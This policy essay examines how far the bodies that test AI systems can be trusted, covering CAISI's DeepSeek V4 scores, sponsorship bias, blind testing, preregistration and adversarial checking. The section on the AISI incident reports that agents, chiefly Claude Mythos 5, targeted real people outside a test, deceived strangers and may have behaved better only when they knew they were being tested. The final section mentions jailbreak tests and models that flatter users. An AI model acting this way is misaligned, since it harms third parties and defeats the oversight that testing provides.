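NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, explains its method in more detail. CAISI used a statistical model from educational testing, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model *i* has ability *θ*ᵢ and task *j* has difficulty *δ*ⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

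1 / (1 + e^(*δ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ)).

CAISI scores models on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 would have about a 75 percent chance of solving a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two months.

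Each side had chosen different benchmarks, and CAISI's weighting also matters. CAISI counts five subjects equally, however many tests each contains. Of the nine tests it ran on V4, only one covered cybersecurity and one covered abstract reasoning, and V4 did badly on both. Three covered mathematics, and V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all of them. A simple average of the tests gives a rough idea of how much the weighting matters.

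| Way of averaging the nine tests | Opus 4.6's lead over V4 |
|---|---|
| Each subject counts equally | 7.7 percentage points |
| Each test counts equally | 4.8 percentage points |

CAISI's choice of weights is defensible. Counting every test equally would give mathematics a third of the weight because it has more tests, and scores above 90 percent are little help in telling which model is better. But neither set of weights is the only correct one, so CAISI should publish the gap under several different sets.

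There are good reasons to think CAISI did not rig the comparison. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running V4 properly. It also included two tests DeepSeek could not easily have trained on, which may explain part of the gap. Most importantly, it reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which went against the official story of American dominance.

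Another government's results help too. In July, Britain's AISI found that V4 and another Chinese open model matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This estimate covers only hacking, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's eight-month estimate, but it supports the basic finding that Chinese models trailed. But Britain is an American ally, so a sceptic in Beijing might want a check from Brazil or Switzerland.

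CAISI's tests of V4 were fairer than the instruction that led to them. CAISI could fix much of this unfairness by choosing models with a rule that doesn't mention nationality, such as testing every released model that reaches a certain level of ability, and by publishing the same tables for each model. American companies might dislike the exposure, but anyone can already test their released models.

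### Two investigations of one incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 targeted an open-source software project. A human reviewer stopped it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI and Anthropic both investigated, and both had something to lose. Fault in the model would mean that Anthropic had built an agent that deceived strangers, and fault in the test would mean that AISI, a government safety body, had given dangerous agents internet access without watching them properly.

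AISI's *Incident Report* came out a week after the discovery. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. AISI admitted that it had:

- deliberately allowed internet access, and not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved;
- lacked monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran;
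- set up some runs so badly that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules.

It also pointed out that the agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. This is a fair reason not to blame the test alone, although it also helps AISI. Some of the report's wording is more favourable to AISI than the facts are. The report stresses that staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

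AISI and Anthropic published further findings on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 bad runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, which is consistent with AISI's total of 10 because that total includes one GPT-5.6 Sol run. Anthropic examined the most serious run in depth and then the other eight. It noted that AISI had switched off the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general-release models, but didn't use this to excuse the model. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

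In October, AISI turned from its own mistakes to the model's. AISI (2026) explained that it had already strengthened its security and now wanted to understand how failures of alignment, meaning a model's failure to act as intended, had contributed. Its researchers recreated the test in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were not real people. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results. That last finding protects AISI against the charge of singling out Anthropic, and it means Anthropic's rivals have similar behaviour to explain.

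| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it might want to play down | Its test design and late detection | The model's dishonesty |
| What it admitted | Poor monitoring and some faulty tasks | Severe misconduct by its model |
| What it studied in October | Simulated repeats with several companies' models | The nine real runs, and comparisons with other models |

The admissions are the most believable parts of both accounts, since each went against the interests of the organisation that made it. The points on which the two disagree call for more caution. Both found that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a dispute over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Better training would be good news for Anthropic, but if test awareness is the explanation, the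 newer models may be no safer outside a test.

Two investigators with a stake in the outcome can also miss the same problem. AISI and Anthropic both want voluntary testing to continue, so neither is the best judge of whether tests like this one should have gone ahead. AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. METR has the right skills, but it names AISI among its supporters and depends on Anthropic for access to models.

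Air accident investigation has a better arrangement. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could investigate the department's regulators as freely as airlines. AI has no similar body. Until one exists, AISI could give the records of all 122 runs to a university team that takes no money from AISI or the AI companies.

### Who runs the international tests

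Several governments testing together might balance the national interests of any one government's evaluator. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the network cannot offer much reassurance in a dispute between American and Chinese companies.

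Its members also don't share the work equally. Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. Singapore and Britain had leading roles in all three. Some members ran models, while others translated prompts, judged answers or wrote tasks for others to run.

| Member | Tests in which it led | Tests in which it ran models | Tests in which it led or designed new parts |
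|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third test, which covered AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them on its own platform and led the analysis. Kenya could therefore add tests for risks that mattered to Kenyans, but there is no record that it could rerun them if it doubted the results.

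This matters because, in the same test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15 to 41 percent of the time, depending on which model did the scoring. In most risk categories, the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, isn't a member, and Kenya didn't control the scoring of Kiswahili.

The division is clear, but its causes are uncertain. Money alone doesn't explain it, since Canada is rich and also has no record of running models. Canada and Kenya may have preferred their roles. The record may also understate what they and others did, because the leading institutes wrote much of it, and the first test's report names only its three leaders.

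Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. It would help neutrality most if a member repeated a sample of the testing it had not led and could publish any disagreement.

In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That would help with the language problem, but the guide does not cover the interpretation of results, which national interests can affect most easily.

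### Which tests a government should write

A government can rely on tests that others develop. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford, compares four arrangements: the government develops a test itself, works with a contractor, gives a grant to an outside group, or leaves development to an AI company. The memo applies nine criteria in two steps to find developers that are capable and suitable.

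Judging ability and suitability separately is useful because the most capable evaluator may have a conflict of interest. A government probably has to write the test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, because that test requires secret knowledge. Testing a model for political propaganda doesn't require such knowledge, and every government has a stake in the results. CAISI would have done better to fund a politically mixed group of outside researchers to write one test for propaganda from any country, and to let them choose the questions.

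Thurnherr and colleagues want governments to support outside test developers with public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and introductions to AI companies. Those introductions would give officials some influence over who gets work, so a government should follow a published rule when deciding whom to introduce. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that developing a test and conducting it can be hard to separate.

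### Protections that other public bodies have

Governments already run bodies whose findings sometimes embarrass them. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility judges whether the government's financial plans are realistic. Parliament created it by statute in 2011, and the chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. In the United States, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, and the bureau announces the dates of its jobs reports in advance.

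| Protection | Example elsewhere | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the head | OBR; Bureau of Labor Statistics | None in law | None in law |
| Legislators' consent to dismissal | OBR | No | No |
| Budget planned over several years | OBR | Partly, through its department's spending plans | No |
| Legal duty to publish | OBR, at least two forecasts a year | No | No, only the Action Plan's instruction on Chinese models |
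| Legal power to obtain evidence | National Transportation Safety Board | No | No |

A fixed term protects an official less than it appears to. In August 2025 Trump fired the labor statistics commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a poor jobs report and well before her term ended. The OBR's rule is stronger because another institution must agree to a dismissal, and Britain could copy it for AISI. Recent Supreme Court decisions make it hard for Congress to protect officials from dismissal by the president in this way.

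Congress could protect CAISI's findings more easily than it could protect CAISI's director. A law could require CAISI to publish every completed assessment on a date announced in advance, whichever country the model comes from. For an unreleased model, the deadline would be counted from the model's release. CAISI could withhold dangerous details but not the overall result. Cabinet secretaries and their staff would see the report at the same time as the public. A similar rule already applies to some official statistics in Britain. A president could still fire the director, but it would be obvious if a report were missing.

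Congress should add a multi-year budget, because a duty to publish means little if CAISI cannot afford the tests. Congress should also establish CAISI's independence before giving the center any power to license private evaluators.

These protections would make both bodies slower to adapt, which is a drawback when AI changes so fast. The law should therefore specify who decides, when results are published and how models qualify for testing, and leave the tests to the staff.

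Access to models is the hardest protection for Britain to create. Parliament could require companies to submit a model before selling it in the country, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. Under a 2024 agreement, the British and American institutes can share access to models. Relying on that agreement would make AISI less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill but more dependent on the White House's.

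## Testing an evaluator for bias

Good rules on funding, selection and publication give an evaluator less reason to favour a company, but they don't show whether its results are fair. Outsiders can test the results by repeating measurements, disguising test cases or comparing how the evaluator treats its funders with how it treats everyone else. These methods catch large biases, but small ones can go unnoticed for years because there are so few frontier models to compare.

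### How sponsorship affects drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on evaluator bias than AI does, because companies and independent researchers have often tested the same products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers on drug and device studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

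Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated the evidence for this figure as low quality. If half the independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 percent of the sponsored ones did.

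Standard measures of study quality did not account for the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as carefully as other studies and were better at concealing who received which treatment, so a checklist of good practice would have missed the problem. However, their conclusions matched their own results less often, so some of the bias may have entered when researchers interpreted their data.

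The Cochrane figures alone don't prove that sponsorship changes results, since companies may pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

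Most of this effect came from publication bias. Companies' trials were more likely to be published if they made the sponsor's drug look good, and adding unpublished trials shrank the effect. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other research practices changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

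Outsiders should measure an evaluator's bias instead of assuming its direction, because sponsors don't always get the more flattering result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of cholesterol-lowering statins reported larger benefits when industry hadn't sponsored them, although only a few of the studies had purely industrial funding. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate animal results.

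### Developers' scores and outside scores

The closest equivalent in AI is to compare the scores developers report for their own models with scores from outside tests. *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) compared 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

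That estimate needs checking, because AI models did much of the matching and an audit of the study found 27 methodological issues. SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's account of its methods, also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with 5.0.

Epoch AI found much closer agreement on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It compared published scores for models from eight developers with its own test results, found no significant differences and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But its margins of error are too wide to support that conclusion. Without Mistral, whose published score came from a third party, the published scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a margin of error of about 2 points, so an average inflation of 2 or even 3 points would fit these results.

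Most scores have no outside comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 98.2 percent of nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. Of 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 had differences above the paper's 5 percent threshold. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation.

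Two scores for the same model can differ for reasons other than evaluator bias. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. A model works through a harness, which is a set of software and tools. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that Astra scored 63 percent with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a powerful one. The same organisation produced both scores, so bias between testers cannot explain the difference.

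Epoch AI found that changing this software moved one model's score on a programming test by up to 15 percent. Some companies that host models also cut off answers or return errors, which lowers scores. A re-tester should therefore run the test twice, first with the evaluator's exact set-up to look for mistakes and then with a standard set-up to see whether the evaluator's choices favoured anyone. A re-test can also reproduce a score inflated by leaked questions, so the re-tester needs some new questions.

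### Separating favouritism from strictness and quality

An evaluator's funders may have higher scores because their models are better. Comparing the evaluator's scores with a re-tester's scores for the same models removes this difference. Let *E*ꜰ and *E*ₒ be the evaluator's average scores for funders' models and other companies' models, and let *R*ꜰ and *R*ₒ be the re-tester's. Then

favouritism = (*E*ꜰ − *R*ꜰ) − (*E*ₒ − *R*ₒ).

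Suppose the evaluator gives its funders' models an average score of 70 and other models 60, while the re-tester gives them 71 and 65. By the re-tester's measure, the funders' models are 6 points better. The evaluator scores both groups lower than the re-tester does, but it scores its funders' models only 1 point lower and the others 5 points lower, so it favours its funders' models by 4 points.

*K-Bench* (2026) used this method on AI models that graded each other's scientific work, and its results show that a strict evaluator can still be biased. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges, but it favoured its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models in the ranking. Grok 4.5 favoured its own work by only 0.11 points.

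A model's favouritism towards its own answers can also be tiny. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 graded several models including itself. When Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 regraded the same answers, the two judges agreed on 99.6 percent of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 had gained 0.22 percentage points from grading itself. Favouritism can probably affect scores more where grading requires judgement than where most answers are plainly right or wrong.

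The formula works only if the re-tester is fair. A re-tester that dislikes the funders would make a neutral evaluator look biased, so using two re-testers with opposing interests is safer. A positive result also doesn't show whether the bias was intentional. For example, a funder may have helped the evaluator configure its models properly, while rivals had no such help. That would be unfair to the rivals even if nobody intended it, and the remedy would be to offer everyone the same help.

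A negative result can also be a sign of bias, because an evaluator might mark its funders down to prove its independence. That would make its warnings about their models less reliable.

### How many models it takes to detect a small bias

Suppose an evaluator's scores differ from independent re-tests with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its funders' models gain 2 points from favouritism. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no bias. With 80 percent power, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2-point bias. The number of models needed in each group is

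*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 2² ≈ 98.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Detecting a bias half as large would require four times as many models.

No evaluator tests anywhere near 98 frontier models from its funders and another 98 from other companies in a year. If four developers each release a model every two months, an evaluator that tests them all tests 24 a year. If two of those developers fund the evaluator, 12 of the models come from funders and 12 from other companies.

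| Years of testing | Models in each group | Smallest bias with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | 24 | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 48 | 2.9 points |
| About 8 | 98 | 2.0 points |

After one year, the chance of detecting the 2-point bias is only about one in six. Even a correct detection would overstate the bias, because the measured difference must reach about 4 points, twice the true bias, to count as significant. The evaluator's staff, methods and funders could all change within eight years.

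Real scores may vary more than in this example. The confidence interval in Donahue's study implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, which would raise the requirement to about 475 models in each group. Repeating each test helps if the variation is random. Four repeats could cut a standard deviation of 5 points to 2.5, and about 25 models in each group would then be enough. But repeats don't remove lasting differences in set-up. Several evaluators could pool their results to learn about their average bias, but they wouldn't learn which of them was responsible for it.

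An evaluator's track record therefore cannot replace safeguards in its design. A government should keep its rules on who pays the evaluator and who picks it, even if a year of re-tests finds no bias. An evaluator that announces "no significant bias" should also publish the margin of error, which in this example is about 4 points either way after a year. Re-tests are still worth the money because they catch gross misconduct quickly. The back-checks in Gujarat worked so well because auditors often filed false reports and there were hundreds of plants to check.

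### Blind proficiency tests

Forensic laboratories face a similar problem, because the right answer in a real case is rarely known. Most give their examiners practice cases, but people may take more care when they know they are being tested. CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, cites a 2014 survey in which 98 percent of laboratories ran proficiency tests but only 10 percent ran blind ones.

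The Houston Forensic Science Center is one of the exceptions. Its quality staff, who work separately from the examiners, fire guns, mark the bullets and cartridge cases with invisible ink, and submit them as if they were ordinary police evidence. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 51 such cases between 2015 and 2021. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one.

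But examiners called about 40 percent of the comparisons "inconclusive", which the laboratory counts as satisfactory if the examiner's reasoning is sound. They did so in 31 percent of comparisons where the same gun had fired both items, and in 74 percent where different guns had. Some of the evidence was deliberately difficult, so caution was often right. Even so, examiners were much less likely to reach the conclusion that could help a suspect. An AI evaluator could show a similar bias without making any false statements, by calling more of its funders' bad results inconclusive.

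The easiest blind test of an AI evaluator would check how its graders judge transcripts of a model's behaviour. An outsider could remove every company name, then label each transcript at random as coming from a funder or a rival. If graders called 60 percent of the "funder" transcripts safe but only 50 percent of the "rival" ones, about 385 transcripts under each label would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An evaluator could collect that many in days. The graders might still recognise a model by its writing style, so the outsider should leave out transcripts where the style is recognisable.

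This would reveal biased grading but not a biased choice of tests. To check the whole evaluation, a neutral body could train an open-weight model to have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of how to make an invented chemical. It could then submit versions of the model under different companies' names and see whether the evaluator found the ability equally often. The companies would have to cooperate, and the disguise would fail with embedded evaluators, who know whose model they are testing.

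### Plans registered before testing

An evaluator can favour a company by trying several reasonable methods and reporting only the one that gives the preferred answer. Registering a plan in advance makes this harder. The plan should name the tests, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules, and state which results would count as unfavourable.

AI researchers rarely link to registered plans. Reuel and colleagues catalogued 635 benchmarks, and none of the records included a link to one. But the technology for locking a plan in advance is simple. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used a digital fingerprint to lock its evaluation plan before data collection. If the researchers found a flaw after running experiments, they kept the original plan as the record for those experiments.

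An evaluator could still try out its methods on an existing model before registering them. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the plan before the model it will be used on is released. In one experiment, they asked AI models to identify AI-written reviews in a collection from 2020, before such models were widely available. They treated every review as human-written, so any sizeable share of "AI" verdicts was false.

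In one experiment, researchers tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced the false result on one model, it failed to do so on the next model 73.9 percent of the time. In a second experiment, on people's diets, the figure was 72.7 percent. Checking each result on the next model would therefore have let through roughly one misleading result in four.

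Registering a test plan in advance suits AI evaluators because developers release new models often. An evaluator could register its plan in January and apply it to the next model each developer releases. It could still choose tests that favor a funder, but letting rival companies and critics comment on the plan before registering it would help expose such choices.

### Counting unfavourable findings

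A单 critical report about a funder is reassuring, but readers learn little from it about what the evaluator left out. Suppose an evaluator completes 20 evaluations, eight of them unfavourable, and publishes all 12 favourable ones but only four of the others. Then 25 percent of its published reports are unfavourable, compared with 40 percent of all its evaluations.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators publish their findings whether favourable or not. To let outsiders check this, an evaluator should announce each evaluation when it starts and later record it as published, delayed or abandoned. The delayed and abandoned evaluations deserve the most attention, because unpublished trials accounted for most of the bias that Oostrom found.

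Even complete counts take a long time to become informative. If an evaluator published unfavourable findings about 40 percent of other companies' models but only 20 percent of its funders', outsiders would need about 80 models in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The difference might also exist because the funders' models are safer. An evaluator could raise its count of unfavourable findings by criticising trivial faults, so outsiders should count only findings that contradict a company's claim or would justify delaying a release.

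Outsiders can also check whether a report's conclusion fits its results, since a poor fit between the two was a weakness of the sponsored drug studies. They could give two experts the results without the conclusion or the company's name, and ask each to write a verdict. If the evaluator's published verdicts were regularly more favorable to its funders than the experts' verdicts, the bias would be in how the evaluator interpreted the results, so re-running the tests would not reveal it.

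## What to use when no neutral evaluator exists

Sometimes everyone able to judge an AI system has a stake in the answer. The people who understand it best may work for its developer, a rival or a group that campaigns against it, so a regulator or buyer has to rely on interested parties. The usual remedy is to make these advisers disclose their interests, but experiments suggest that disclosure can make their advice worse. It often helps more to have opponents check each other, to use tests run by whoever would bear the losses from a failure, or to let outsiders test freely.

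### The case against putting neutrality first

People with ties to the industry often have useful knowledge of it. Someone who helped train a frontier model knows which records to ask for, including some that an outsider may not know exist. A government that rejects everyone who has worked for a developer, used its free computing power or made friends there may be left with people a developer can easily mislead.

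A body with no stake also loses nothing when it misses a problem, because it can follow its procedure, file a report and be paid the same. A study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 supports this worry. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

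Similarly, in AI, many of the researchers who exposed private testing on Chatbot Arena worked for Cohere, whose place on the leaderboard gave them a reason to investigate.

The argument is persuasive about who should search for evidence, but much less so about who should judge it. American whistleblowers get a share only if the government recovers money, so they can't collect on their word alone. The auditors' poor record isn't evidence against neutrality, because the companies they checked were paying them. People with a strong interest in the outcome can search for the evidence, as long as the rules treat both sides alike and someone else decides what it shows.

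### Disclosing the conflict

Nearly every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure costs little and lets everyone carry on as before. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether it protects the people who receive advice.

In their experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University took the role of adviser or estimator. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their own estimate was. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while the others earned more when the estimate was too high. Half of the advisers paid for high estimates disclosed this incentive in large bold type under their advice,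 and the other half did not mention it.

| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
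| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice, but not enough, and their errors grew. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the estimator to discount their advice and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

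Cain acknowledges a weakness in the experiment in a dissertation also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice often happened to be closer to the truth, and discounting it could make an estimate worse. A second experiment with 261 people therefore used local house prices, which participants estimated more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the warning by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it, while advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000.

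Later work found that disclosure helps under some conditions. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), people discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest tended to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. An AI evaluator should therefore disclose its ties before starting work, while it can still drop them.

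Competition between advisers may help too. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen advice and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But those advisers competed for the people who relied on their advice, whereas AI evaluators usually compete for business from the companies they test, which may prefer leniency.

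Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. An evaluator affected by moral seduction sincerely believes its own report, so a reader has little idea how much to discount it. A list of ties is still worth publishing because it helps outsiders decide what to re-test, but it cannot make a conflicted report reliable.

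### Setting interested parties against each other

Courts often find the truth by hearing two parties who each want to win. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) worked out when this should succeed, using a model in which parties can withhold facts but cannot forge them.

Suppose a developer can either prove its model's risk score, from 1 for safe to 5 for dangerous, or stay silent. If the regulator treats silence as a 5, any developer with a lower score does better by proving it, so the regulator learns the score even though its only source is an interested party. If the regulator treats silence as a 3, developers with a 4 or 5 will stay silent. Treating silence as a 5 works only if the regulator knows that the score exists and which way the developer wants to push the decision.

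An opponent can make up for a less knowledgeable regulator. Let *x* be the facts and *d*\*(*x*) the decision the regulator would make if it knew them all. Suppose that for every other decision *d*, some party *i* prefers the fully informed one:

*u*ᵢ(*d*\*(*x*), *x*) > *u*ᵢ(*d*, *x*).

*u*ᵢ is how much party *i* values a decision. If the regulator is about to choose wrongly, a party that prefers the right decision gains by proving the facts, so the wrong decision cannot last. For example, if a developer wants to release a model and a rival wants to delay it, whichever party favors the right decision has a reason to show why it is right.

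*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives another reason to hire two partisans instead of one impartial investigator. A regulator might allow a model's limited release by default, but allow full release if there is evidence of safety and ban the model if there is evidence of danger. If an investigator finds both kinds of evidence, they cancel out and the default stands, as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator whose pay depends on the decision may therefore lose money by being thorough.

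In a simple version of the model, each search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *p*. The investigator receives a bonus *w* if the decision departs from the default. Searching both sides brings an average profit of 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w* − 2*K*, and searching one side brings *pw* − *K*. The investigator will search both sides only if

*w* ≥ *K* / (*p*(1 − 2*p*)).

If each search costs $100,000 and has a 40 percent chance of success, a single investigator needs a bonus of at least $1.25 million to search both sides. The regulator would pay it 48 percent of the time, or $600,000 on average, for $200,000 of work. If the regulator instead hired one advocate for each side and paid only the winner, a bonus of about $417,000 would be enough. Each advocate would win 24 percent of the time, so the total cost would average $200,000. If each search had at least a 50 percent chance of success, no bonus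 of this kind would make the single investigator search both sides.

The advantage depends partly on how the regulator pays. If it can check that an investigator carried out both searches, it can pay a fixed fee. But *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward the information provided, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Opponents also tend to be diligent in practice. In the laboratory test in *Information gatekeepers* (2011), adversaries collected more evidence than the theory predicted in 39 percent of cases and less in 8 percent.

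Relying on opposing parties doesn't help if they share an interest in the wrong decision. Two developers that use the same weak method to monitor their AI agents may both prefer that a regulator never learns how often it fails. An opponent is also useless if it cannot get the evidence. A rival may suspect that a developer's training logs contain something alarming, but it cannot prove this without seeing them. An advocate who finds evidence for the other side also has a reason to hide it.

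Emons and Fluet (2016) show that when reporting facts is even slightly costly, opposed parties typically never reveal everything. They find that a decision-maker can sometimes do better by barring one side from reporting, or by helping the parties coordinate. A regulator that hires advocates should therefore ask both sides for specific records and give them equal access and time.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

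In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each switched off some external safeguards for the other's tests, and they published their findings in August.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on tests of resisting "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. On one of these tests, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and invented more facts.

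Anthropic's tests also produced findings that favored its rival, OpenAI. VentureBeat reports that o3 appeared better aligned than Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would help simulated users with drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Both companies' models sometimes flattered users or went along with harmful decisions.

Each company's tests could have distorted the comparison. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from people who had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, which may have made Claude look better. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models for scoring, and its software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. This possible disadvantage makes o3's good result more believable and the criticism of other OpenAI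 models somewhat less so.

The exercise only partly met the conditions in Milgrom and Roberts's model. The companies compete for customers, so each has a reason to expose the other's faults. But both also want the public to trust AI and governments to trust voluntary testing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) suggests that these shared interests may have grown since. The companies did publish flaws that their models had in common, which counts against simple collusion. Hidden evidence was the bigger problem, because neither company could test the other's unreleased models.

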